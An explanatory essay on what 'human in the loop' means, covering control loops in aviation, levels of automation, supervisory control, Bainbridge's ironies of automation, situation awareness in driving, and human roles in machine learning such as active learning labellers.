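# What "human in the loop" means in autonomous systems, and why there is no agreed definition

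## Control loops, cockpit automation and the origin of the phrase

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which a person takes part in operating an automatic system. Engineers use it for pilots and for test subjects in flight simulators. Military writers use it for the crew who fire a missile. Computer scientists use it for people who label training data or who approve the steps of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. These roles differ widely, since a pilot moves an aircraft while a data labeller may never see the system that uses the labels. Policies often call for a human in the loop as if its meaning were settled, but no definition is generally accepted.

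Some of the trouble comes from the word "loop", which is engineers' shorthand for "control loop", a circuit in which a system measures a result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) says the word "likely" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such circuits.

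### Holding 10,000 feet

Suppose a pilot flying by hand wants to fly at 10,000 feet and the altimeter reads 9,950. The pilot eases the controls back, the aircraft climbs, and the pilot checks the altimeter again. That second check closes the loop, because it feeds the result of the action back to the pilot. If the pilot instead pulled back for ten seconds without looking at the altimeter, the control would be "open-loop", and a gust would leave the aircraft at the wrong height.

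A little arithmetic shows why engineers care about what sits in the circuit. Call the height h, and suppose that the pilot (or a machine) sets the climb in proportion to the error:

climb rate = k × (10,000 − h)

With k at 0.1 per second, an error of 50 feet produces a climb of 5 feet a second, or 300 feet a minute. The climb slows as the error shrinks, to about 18 feet after ten seconds and 2.5 feet after thirty. These figures assume that the correction follows the reading at once, but a person needs time to look, judge and move. In this simple model, which ignores the time the aircraft itself takes to respond, the height still settles without overshooting if the delay is no more than about 3.7 seconds. With a longer delay the aircraft overshoots and swings back, and past about 15.7 seconds each swing is larger than the one before, because the pilot is always correcting an error that no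 longer exists.

A control engineer treats the pilot as an element of the circuit, like a sensor or a motor, with a delay and a strength of response. The human is in the loop because the signal passes through the human, regardless of who gives permission or holds responsibility.

When the pilot sets the autopilot to 10,000 feet and switches on altitude hold, a sensor measures the height, a computer subtracts it from the target, and a motor moves the control surfaces on the tail. The control loop that used to run through the pilot's eyes and hands now runs through the machine. The pilot still watches the altimeter and can switch off the autopilot or set another height.

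Whether this pilot is in the loop depends on which loop we mean. The pilot is not part of the loop that holds the height, since the aircraft would stay at 10,000 feet even if the pilot fell asleep. But there is a slower loop around that one, in which the pilot checks whether the autopilot is doing its job and takes over if it isn't, and the pilot is an indispensable part of it. C. E. Billings, who wrote guidelines on cockpit automation for NASA in 1991, defined automation as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. Gawron (2019) reports in *Automation in Aviation* that this definition has been widely accepted. Taken strictly, it leaves no room for a human inside the automated function, so any human in the loop has to be in another loop around it.

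### Several loops in one aircraft

A real airliner has more than two loops. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes four "loops of automation" that Captain Etienne Tarnowski distinguished, each with its own time constant, roughly how long the loop takes to respond to a change.

| Loop | What the automation handles | Time constant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
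| Flight control | One quantity at a time, such as speed or heading | About 500 milliseconds | Autopilots flew on airliners from the 1930s |
| Guidance | Several quantities together | About 15 seconds | Early 1980s |
| Navigation | Guidance joined to flight management | About 1 minute | Mid-1980s |
| Air traffic management | Coordination between aircraft and the ground | About 10 minutes | The newest of the four |

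The loops are nested, and each outer loop supplies targets to the one inside it. The flight plan calls for a certain height by a certain point, guidance works out a climb that will get there, and flight control moves the surfaces. As each loop became automatic, the pilot moved outward. Boy calls this a shift from control to management, because the pilot came to manage the systems that control the aircraft's path. By his account, when the highly automated Airbus A320 arrived in the late 1980s, the industry at first took it for one more step in a gradual development, although the pilot's job had become a different one.

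A pilot in cruise may therefore be outside the half-second and fifteen-second loops, have little to do in the one-minute loop, and be busy in the ten-minute loop, agreeing a new route with air traffic control. Whether this pilot is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant.

Writers also disagree on how to divide the loops. Billings used three (inner, intermediate and outer) and put holding a heading in the intermediate one, while Tarnowski put it in the first and fastest. Merat and colleagues also use three for driving. The innermost covers steering and pedal corrections, which take milliseconds to seconds. The next covers manoeuvres such as lane changes, which take seconds to minutes, and the outermost covers the choice of route, which takes minutes to hours. They add that these loops depend heavily on one another in manual driving, because a small movement of the wheel changes which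 hazards the driver will meet, and a missed turn changes the route.

Merat and her co-authors were a working group of human-factors specialists (people who study how humans and machines perform together) from universities, car makers and a US road-safety regulator. They came from Europe, North America and Japan, and met to define "out of the loop". Early on, they found that they disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was.

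### Simulators and a patent

In one long-standing technical use, the human in the loop is a test subject. In what older writing calls a man-in-the-loop simulation, a real person works real or mock controls while a computer calculates how the vehicle would respond. Engineers simulate the aircraft rather than the pilot because they can write equations for the aircraft that are good enough to learn from, but have none as good for the person. Boy recommends the method to designers, who can simulate an entire aircraft, have a pilot fly it and watch what the pilot does while the design can still change. The drawback is that the same inputs won't reliably give the same result, as they usually do when a simulation runs wholly inside a computer.

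*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) lists modelling and simulation among the fields from which it takes the concept of a human in the loop. In that field, the phrase distinguishes simulation runs that include a person from those that don't. The person provides realistic behaviour and has no duty to catch the machine's mistakes.

The negative form, "out of the loop", appears in a 1972 US patent, which Merat and colleagues count among the earliest uses. Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace described situations in which "the controller could be left out of the loop" while the computer directed the aircraft. *Method and Apparatus for Vehicle Traffic Control* makes claims about air traffic control, not cockpits. The system measures the position of every aircraft in an area, computes courses and speeds, works out which aircraft will come too close to one another, and sends instructions to keep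 them apart. In one version, it repeats this cycle at least every six seconds. Another claim adds a display on which a controller can watch for conflicts, and a means of passing information to each aircraft.

So Meilander imagined taking the controller on the ground out of the loop that manages traffic. Pilots could stay in the loop that flies the aircraft, since another of the patent's claims gives the pilot of an aircraft on a collision course a warning and a suggested manoeuvre. According to Merat and colleagues, Meilander did not define the expression. Perhaps his readers already knew it or he thought it was self-explanatory, but one patent isn't enough evidence to tell which.

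### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the fullest early account of a person outside a fast loop and inside a slower one, which he called supervisory control. In the definition that Rahwan quotes, human operators intermittently program, and continually receive information from, "a computer that itself closes an autonomous control loop". The pilot using altitude hold roughly fits this definition, because the pilot sets the altitude and monitors the system while the computer makes the corrections.

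Sheridan developed much of this for undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially of their mechanical arms and sensors. (A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance.) The Office of Naval Research funded Sheridan's research on such systems, according to an old Naval Ocean Systems Center report that went online in 2026. The Center was also building a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible.

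Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a working example, a computer-controlled manipulator called SUPERMAN. The operator handled high-level functions related to the unpredictable parts of a task, and supervised the machine as it carried out the well-defined subtasks. Signal delay is one reason to divide the work this way under water. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres a second, so an acoustic signal takes about four seconds to make the round trip to a vehicle three kilometres down. That is a long delay for an operator trying to steady a mechanical arm by hand, but it matters much less if the operator only has to tell the arm which object to pick up.

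*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how people now use the phrase, redraws a diagram of the arrangement from Sheridan's group. A sensor, a controller and an actuator form a loop that can run without a human, and a longer circuit includes a human who monitors, operates or reprograms that loop. The paper suggests that this may be one of the earliest such drawings to show a loop, and accepts it as a real case of a human in the loop. By 1983 supervisory control was a recognised kind of job on land as well. The National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), observed that over the previous fifteen years automation had created jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

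Sheridan and Verplank's report also gave the field its best-known scale of "levels of automation", which ranks ways to divide work between person and computer. Gawron reprints the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approved". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upward it acts first. It always tells the human something afterwards at level 7, does so on request at level 8, tells the human only what it selects at level 9, and ignores the human at level 10.

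If the operator is away and doesn't respond, a level 5 system does nothing, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead with the action. On the screen, the difference between the two levels might be only the wording next to one button.

Other researchers made the same distinction under other names. Endsley and Kiris, in a 1995 study that Gawron summarises, used a five-step scale in which the human must agree to the system's decision at one step and can only veto it at the next. Billings distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under consent, the automation pursues the goals the pilot has given it but needs the pilot's agreement before starting a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. The A320, the first such case Billings knew of, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under exception, the automation does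 everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects, as when a flight management computer flies a stored route from end to end.

Billings preferred consent where it was practical because it keeps the pilot involved and aware of what comes next, but he worried that the consent would become perfunctory. He also saw that the term could be applied very broadly. Swept-wing jets have a yaw damper, a device that works continuously to stop the nose from swinging from side to side. Because pilots in older aircraft could switch it off, he wrote, one could argue that even the yaw damper ran by consent. If leaving a device on counts as consent, then consent and exception are the same thing, so they differ only when consent means a positive act.

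A single scale also doesn't show which functions are automated. Parasuraman and his co-authors separated four that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can gather information almost fully automatically and still leave the choice of action entirely to a person. In 1987, Earl Wiener had already proposed treating how much the computer controls and how much it monitors as separate dimensions. With altitude hold, the computer controls the altitude while the pilot monitors it, but a pilot can also fly by hand while a computer monitors the altitude and sounds an alarm when needed.

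Later writers summarized this with three prepositions. A person is *in* the loop when the system waits for them to act before continuing. A person is *on* the loop when the system runs by itself while they watch it and can stop it or change what it does. In debates about weapons, *out of* the loop describes a system that acts with no human able to intervene, but human-factors researchers use the same phrase for an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing.

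These labels do not fit the history very well. Sheridan's supervisor watches a computer that runs by itself, which the three-way division would call "on the loop". Wilson and colleagues call that same supervisor "in the loop", and Rahwan gives a pilot overseeing an autopilot as an example of a human in the loop.

### Whether the concept came from aviation

The loop is a concept from control engineering in general, though people often trace the human in the loop to aviation. Aviation did adopt the concept early, and the cockpit has been a major focus of research on automation safety. But the scale that authors now cite when they write about aircraft first appeared in a report about undersea vehicles. The 1972 patent does come from aviation, if air traffic control counts. Even so, neither Merat and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues claim to have found the first use. Each offers an example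 as possibly or roughly the earliest, since two documents can't support a much stronger claim.

Rahwan lists simulation, supervisory control and interactive machine learning among the sources of the phrase, but does not list aviation separately. In interactive machine learning, a program learns from people's corrections. He counts someone who marks an email as spam as a human in the loop of the spam filter.

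In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will do anything. Wilson and colleagues separate this information loop from the control loop, in which information flows one way and instructions flow back, and they think that writers on AI shift from one meaning to the other. They also argue that a system that makes decisions, rather than steering a machine, has no loop, because its decisions do not routinely return to the source of the information. That seems right for a single loan application. But a bank that refits its scoring model every year on who repaid does have a loop, though a very slow one, and the officer who signs off today's loan may have no part in it.

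*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a different division, into three lineages. In the aviation lineage, the human must prevent unintended harm; in the autonomous-weapons lineage, the human authorises consequential actions; and in the machine-learning lineage, the human's responses train the model. These are better read as categories of purpose than as a history, because the paper lists them in one sentence without tracing who borrowed from whom. One of the two works it cites for the aviation lineage, Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), is mainly about the automation of industrial processes.

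As a way of sorting the human's purposes, the three-lineage account does explain why the phrase is now so hard to define. Mitchell and colleagues think the three lineages have converged on the user of an AI agent. When the agent asks to delete some files and the user clicks "approve", the user is supposed to be both catching any error and authorising the deletion, and the click may later become training data.

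## In the loop as the operator's awareness and readiness

Suppose two pilots sit in identical cockpits with altitude hold switched on. One is watching the instruments and the other has fallen asleep. A control engineer would draw the same diagram for both. But if the autopilot fails, only the first pilot is likely to notice before the aircraft has strayed far from its set altitude.

Many human-factors researchers say a person is in the loop when that person knows what the system is doing and can take over, regardless of the role the system's design gives them. They argue that designers cannot foresee every failure, so they count on a person to deal with the ones they missed. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led paper on new kinds of aircraft, cites figures on major incidents in which pilots prevented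 a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist for the malfunction. Pilots without a checklist have to improvise, and to do that they need to know what the aircraft is doing.

### Control loops and information loops

A person is in the control loop when their actions affect the system being controlled, and in the information loop when their knowledge of that system is up to date. A pilot monitoring altitude hold is in the information loop but outside the fast control loop. A driver who steers along a familiar road while thinking about dinner is in the control loop but may barely be in the information loop.

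The two loops are separate, but people who stop controlling a system tend to become less aware of what it is doing. For example, suppose a tank drains at a steady 40 litres a minute, and an automatic controller holds its level constant using an inlet valve that can admit up to 100. A leak starts, and grows by one litre a minute every minute. The controller opens the valve further and further to compensate, so the level gauge does not move for an hour. By then the leak is running at 60 litres a minute and the valve is fully open, so the level starts to fall, by 50 litres in the first ten minutes and 450 in the first half hour. An operator working the valve by hand would have had to keep opening it, and would probably have suspected a leak long before the gauge moved.

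Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can camouflage a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a process plant designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which were not chosen because people do them well. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

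Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The operator has to judge how strongly to correct and when, the same two quantities (k and the delay) that decided whether the aircraft at 10,000 feet settled or swung. Bainbridge observed that disuse erodes these refinements in particular, so an expert who has only watched a screen for a long time may have become a beginner again. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process when this person takes over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

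Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, and she called this knowledge working storage. It consists of the operator's predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has to act with much less information.

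Even a diligent monitor may fail to keep this picture up to date. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. In slides from 2000, Endsley lists an accident of this kind, in which a Northwest MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987. The crew did not know that the flaps and slats were wrongly set, or that the automatic warning for that mistake had failed.

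Bainbridge described checking a computer's decisions as "an impossible task" for a person when the computer was installed because it makes those decisions better than people do. The computer works faster and weighs more factors than the person can follow, so the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is hard to see why human judgement should be trusted to overrule the computer if it was not good enough to make the decision.

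Her last irony is that the automated plants that rarely need human help may need to spend the most on training their operators, because the daily work gives operators no practice. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, but operators can still use them to practise general strategies on faults that are new to them but known to the trainer.

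The paper is a short review, and not all the studies in it favour keeping people in the fast loop. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better when there was a single loop, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself reported more planning with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think about other things. So a pilot who leaves the fastest loop may gain a better grasp of the slower ones.

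The half-hour limit also may not apply to every kind of monitoring. Neogi and colleagues note that the Fitts report, an influential early comparison of what people and machines do well, described people as poor *passive* monitors, not as poor monitors in general. Someone who has to act on the readings may stay attentive longer than someone who only looks at them.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's argument to the usual remedies of human-factors engineering itself, including training and procedures. They take an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, to be a solution that worsens the problem it is meant to solve.

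### Situation awareness and the failed expert system

Bainbridge's operator lacks what Mica Endsley calls situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next. A pilot perceives that the altimeter reads 9,950 feet, understands that altitude hold has disconnected, and projects that the plane will soon be at an altitude where other aircraft are flying. A pilot can easily have the first part without the other two.

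In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation reduces this awareness and whether the loss matters. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge), which then failed. Endsley and Kiris used their five-step scale to vary how much control participants had. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on participants' level of control.

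The result has several possible explanations, including lapses in vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback that operators receive. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in the system's answers instead of working out their own. If they were right, giving operators more information may not help much, because they would still lack the understanding that comes from doing the work. However, the result concerns decision speed in one task, which is not enough to predict how a pilot or a plant operator would perform.

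According to Merat and colleagues, earlier experimental work of this kind by Wickens and Kessel had found by 1981 that pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the controlled system behaved, and recovered less well. Merat and colleagues credit Endsley and her co-authors with first formalising the concept.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley later summarized the problem as the automation conundrum, which the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reprints. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation can mean more automated functions, higher levels of automation, longer periods of use or longer sequences of tasks.

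Better automation can still make the whole system safer, even if the operator becomes less likely to catch a failure. In an invented example, a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator catches nine failures out of ten, so one failure gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, and the operator, who now sees a failure only once in 10,000 hours, catches just half of them. One failure now gets through every 20,000 hours, so the system as a whole is only twice as reliable. A safety case that still assumed the operator would catch nine in ten would understate the rate of uncaught failures by a factor of five.

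The same glossary includes a related finding by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), the "lumberjack effect". More automation gives better results while it works, but people also come to depend on it more, which may leave them worse off when it fails.

### Two tests for a driver

By the time Merat and colleagues met, researchers on automated driving were using "out of the loop" in at least two ways. Some meant that the driver had stopped steering and braking, while others meant that the driver had stopped paying attention, and some linked the phrase to daydreaming. A working group that supported United Nations vehicle regulation had defined out-of-the-loop drivers as "not immediately aware" of the vehicle and the traffic because they are not actively monitoring, deciding or providing input. Merat and colleagues, a group of sixteen specialists, objected that this definition left its key terms undefined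 and ignored the different levels of driving.

Even the word "control" was ambiguous, because psychologists also use it to mean effortful, conscious attention, as opposed to automatic habit. A practised driver on an empty road has plenty of control in the engineering sense but perhaps little in the psychological sense.

The group settled on two tests, whether the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

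| Physical control? | Monitoring? | State of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In the loop |
| No | Yes | On the loop |
| No | No | Out of the loop |
| Yes | No | Out of the loop |

This definition differs most from the control engineer's in the last row. The daydreaming driver has both hands on the wheel and makes every steering correction, yet Merat and colleagues classify that driver as out of the loop, because in their scheme physical control is not enough without monitoring.

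They also require a driver who is monitoring to understand how the situation will develop, including what any automation is doing, and not just look at the road. This need not take conscious effort, so an experienced driver can be in the loop largely by habit. The states have no sharp boundaries between them. For example, if the car steers but keeps passing forces back through the wheel, the driver remains partly in the steering loop.

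Two kinds of measurement have been proposed for judging whether a driver is in the loop. Sensors in the vehicle show whether the driver is steering or braking, and how quickly the driver's hands return to the wheel after automation. Cameras and other sensors monitoring the driver record gaze, posture or heart rate, and questionnaires can add the driver's own account. Studies have generally found that as automation increases, drivers look around more and watch the centre of the road less.

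This is somewhat circular. Merat and colleagues wanted to separate the state of being out of the loop from its consequences, but they also say that drivers can be assumed to be out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would when driving manually. Tracking gaze with a camera is a more independent check, but where drivers look doesn't establish what they understand, which the definition depends on. Merat and colleagues also wrote that the common claim that automation impairs drivers' ability to step in still lacked concrete support.

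The definitions apply only where the maker intends the driver to supervise. If a car is designed to need no supervision, its driver is out of the loop on purpose, and the group does not count a crash in that mode as a human-factors problem. The group adds that such a car may not perform as designed, in which case the driver may need to stay on the loop.

### Revisions from aviation

Aviation writers have drawn the lines differently. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, puts people in the loop when they directly control the machine, and on the loop when their only job is to make sure that the automation works as designed. They are out of the loop when they have no control, or even just no feedback on how the automation is performing. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher who also holds an airline pilot's certificate, illustrates being out of the loop with someone who sets a coffee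 maker and goes to bed. To supervise the coffee maker all night, that person would have to stay awake and know every state it passes through and when each change is due.

Airline dispatchers increasingly rely on machine-learning programs that produce flight plans from winds, weights, crew hours and many other variables. Barshi considers feedback so important that he counts these dispatchers as out of the loop, even when they are working and alert, because they mostly cannot see how the program reached its plan. For Merat and colleagues, the classification would depend on whether such a person can still be said to monitor.

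The National Academies glossary defines "on the loop" differently from both. It uses the term only for systems that run too fast, or at too great a volume, for people to be expected to prevent errors, though people may still be able to switch the automation off or adjust it from an outer loop. A driver who watches an automated car closely enough to prevent a crash is therefore on the loop by Merat and colleagues' definition but not by the glossary's.

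The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes two of its six categories of AI partly by whether the system must be able to share situation awareness with its user. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out the categories, which range from machine-learning support (1A) to a system that runs everything with no possibility of human intervention (3B). A "cooperative" system (2A) helps the user with the user's own goal and need not share situation awareness, whereas a "collaborative" one (2B) must be capable of sharing it. At 3A, the AI runs the operation while a human oversees it and can step in. Because this category describes what the human is permitted to do, a system would still be 3A if its supervisor had lost track of the operation.

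### Whether a specification can include a state of mind

A definition based on awareness is hard to write into rules, because the same driver in the same car can be on the loop at one junction and out of it at the next. A manufacturer can specify a braking distance, but it can't specify that the driver will understand what the car is doing, and an inspector can't check that understanding by examining a parked car. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argue that maintaining situation awareness takes mental resources that the task in hand also needs, so awareness may slip when the pilot is busiest. Neogi and colleagues observe that people usually don't notice missed monitoring while everything is going well.

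Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies on complex process-control tasks, human-factors models were of little use in predicting how people would perform. They prefer to build prototypes and test them with people. Their criticism counts against certifying a design based on a model alone, but it still allows testing operators directly.

Aviation regulators address awareness indirectly, by regulating what it depends on. US airworthiness rules for large aircraft require installed equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and to be designed so that the crew can intervene as the task demands. Safety analysts must also describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. According to Neogi and colleagues, relying on that response requires the pilot to have enough time, enough situation awareness and skills that have not decayed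 too far. If one of these is missing, the analyst may have to stop counting the pilot as a safeguard.

One of the projects they review suggests that much of this is up to the designer. Researchers at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and sixty flights, and gave one vehicle a failing battery. No kind of monitoring they tried detected the problem perfectly, and accuracy varied with how information was spread across the team and when the checks took place. Boredom can't explain the misses, since this was a computational model, but the timing of checks and access to information can, and a designer can specify both.

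After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the industry's standards committees to deal with human responses more thoroughly, because crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect. Neogi and colleagues report that the industry still has no well-established document on how to validate those expectations. For now, a regulator can require the conditions for awareness and test crews in a simulator, but it still cannot know whether a particular pilot will be in the loop, in this sense, on a particular flight.

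Engineers are also trying to measure the operator's state in real time. Some cars already check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, but Barshi thinks makers of air traffic control equipment are unlikely to do the same. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a cockpit prototype called FOCUS, which uses body sensors to detect when a sudden event has startled a single pilot, an effect that usually lasts about 20 seconds. If the pilot isn't looking at the instrument the emergency procedure requires, FOCUS highlights it. In two simulations of a lightning strike, the project found that FOCUS helped airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly. The paper adds that pilots may not want this data recorded, because it could affect whether they are judged medically fit to keep their licences.

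## Meng's broad definition of a process that needs human intervention

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls a process human-in-the-loop when it needs human intervention. This is much wider than the definition human-factors researchers use, under which a pilot who falls asleep drops out of the loop even though nothing in the cockpit has changed. Meng's definition depends on whether the process could do without people, so the pilot's state of mind doesn't matter.

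Meng (2023), the founding editor of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, gave the definition in an editorial there titled *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop, Behind the Loop*. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), researchers at George Washington University, summarize it in slides titled *What is Human-in-the-Loop, Really?* They say a human is in the loop when human involvement is "strictly necessary" to complete the task, and on the loop when the human only supervises. They cite both Meng and a Forbes column by Michael Amori for this contrast but quote neither, so "strictly", which makes the condition stronger than "needs", may be their own word.

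Meng's full title, which ends with "Above the Loop", places people both behind the loop and above it but does not explain either position. The people behind the loop may be those who build the system, and the people above it those who set its aims, but the title alone can't confirm that. Singh and Szajnfarber's slides use neither term, and neither does the title of their later paper, which lists five other prepositions (in, on, over, along and under).

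Meng's definition applies whatever the person's job and whenever they act. It covers a pilot flying by hand, because the aircraft won't hold its height otherwise. It also covers an analyst who decides which faulty records to drop before a program fits a model, and a worker who labels photographs for a company. The editorial's readers come from many fields, which may be one reason to prefer a definition that doesn't rely on any one field's idea of a loop.

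Other broad definitions differ from Meng's mainly in the verb. Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, requires only that a system "include human feedback or intervention" as part of its operation. A chatbot with a thumbs-up button could meet that definition even if it would run just as well without the button. Mitchell and colleagues require active participation, which may mean giving feedback, validating outputs, making decisions or labelling data.

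### Active learning and the labeller

The case for a wide definition is easiest to see in machine learning, where people take part at many stages. Singh and Szajnfarber note that people create, transform and annotate the data, set the objectives and verify the results during training, and design the system's architecture. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) covers a similar range, from data collection through training to inference, the use of a trained model on new cases. A definition restricted to the moment of decision would leave out most of these people.

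Labelling is the simplest case. Rahwan notes that workers who labelled training data produced benchmarks that spurred major advances in computer vision. But labels cost money because somebody has to look at every example, so *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) describes the field's aim as training an accurate model at minimum cost.

One way to reduce the cost is active learning, in which the program selects the examples that a person will label. Suppose a company wants a spam filter and has 100,000 unlabelled emails, but can afford to label only a thousand.

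1. A person labels a starting batch of 100 emails as spam or not spam.
2. The program fits a model to this batch, and the model gives every other email a probability p of being spam.
3. The program picks out the 50 emails about which the model is least certain, which are those with p closest to 0.5.
4. A person labels these 50.
5. The program adds them to the training data, fits the model again and returns to step 2, until the money runs out or the filter stops improving.

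A common measure of the uncertainty in step 3 is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9 and about 0.08 when p is 0.99. If the model gives an email a 99% chance of being spam, a person who confirms that it is spam adds very little information.

An idealised case shows how much labelling this can save. Suppose 1,000 emails are ranked by some score, and every email above an unknown point is spam while every email below it is not. If the program always asks about the email in the middle of the stretch still in doubt, each answer halves that stretch, so ten answers are enough to find the boundary. Ten labels on emails picked at random would leave about 165 in doubt on average. Real emails don't line up so neatly, and people often find the ones nearest the boundary hard to judge too, so the real saving is usually smaller.

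Active learning contains a loop in a sense close to the engineer's, because the model's output determines which emails the person sees, and the person's answers change the model. Wilson and colleagues reject the word "loop" for most decision systems but accept it for this kind of learning. They add that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

Suppose a new kind of scam appears and the model gives it a 1% chance of being spam. The procedure above puts these emails at the bottom of the queue, so the labeller will probably never see them. In its plain form, active learning directs people to cases where the model is uncertain, so it is poorly suited to finding cases where the model is confident but wrong. A reviewer whose job was to catch dangerous mistakes would want to see some of these.

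Rahwan also applies the term "active learning" to the spam button in an email service. This is a loose use of the term, because the user rather than the program chose the email. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe active learning more strictly, as a system that repeatedly queries an annotator about the examples it is most uncertain about. They note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both this annotator and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

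The spam button also shows that a process can need people without needing any particular person. The filter works as before if one user never reports anything, but it would probably fall behind as spammers changed their methods if all the users stopped reporting. Meng's definition can count these users as in the loop as a group, but it is harder to say whether any one of them is.

### Tight loops and slow loops

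The definition sets no time limit either. Rahwan writes that the person who answers for a system's mistakes may be in a tight control loop, like a drone operator, or in a much slower one, like the programmers in the multi-year development of an autonomous vehicle. A three-year development cycle is more than 150,000 times as long as the slowest loop in Captain Tarnowski's scheme for airliners, which had a time constant of about ten minutes.

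People in fast and slow loops can do different things. A drone operator who sees that the target is a civilian can call off the strike. If a car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian, its programmers can correct the next version, but they can't protect that pedestrian.

Rahwan still counts the programmers because he gives the human two functions. The first is to spot and correct misbehaviour, as when a credit scoring system refuses an adult whose age was mistyped and a person notices the error from the applicant's photograph. The second is to be accountable for the system's mistakes, so that somebody bears the consequences and has an incentive to reduce them. A programmer can be accountable years later, but won't be there to notice the error from the photograph. A company could therefore truthfully say that it has humans in the loop and mean only that somebody is accountable for the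 system's mistakes.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) has since extended the loop further, to "loops" of requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. It is hard to think of an AI system with no people in any of these.

### What "need" can mean

A process can need human intervention in two senses. It may be unable to continue without it, as a car can't run without fuel. Or it may be able to continue but unsafe to leave alone, like construction work without a safety inspector. Which systems fit the definition depends on which sense is meant.

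On the first reading, the process cannot finish without a person. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022) start from this kind of need in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, writing that machines still cannot fully accomplish many computing tasks. This reading is also close to the narrow definition that Baum and Laux defend, under which there is no decision without the human's contribution.

A process may need human intervention to finish because the machine lacks some ability, or because a designer has made it wait. Singh and Szajnfarber's slides give the Patriot, a US air and missile defence system, as an example. In semi-automatic mode, it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator overrides it. The Patriot therefore needs a person only in semi-automatic mode, even though its abilities are the same in both modes.

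When the need comes from a machine's lack of ability, it can disappear as machines improve. For example, a company might replace the people who label emails for its spam filter with a language model that labels equally well. On the first reading, the training process would no longer be human-in-the-loop, even though the resulting filter may be identical.

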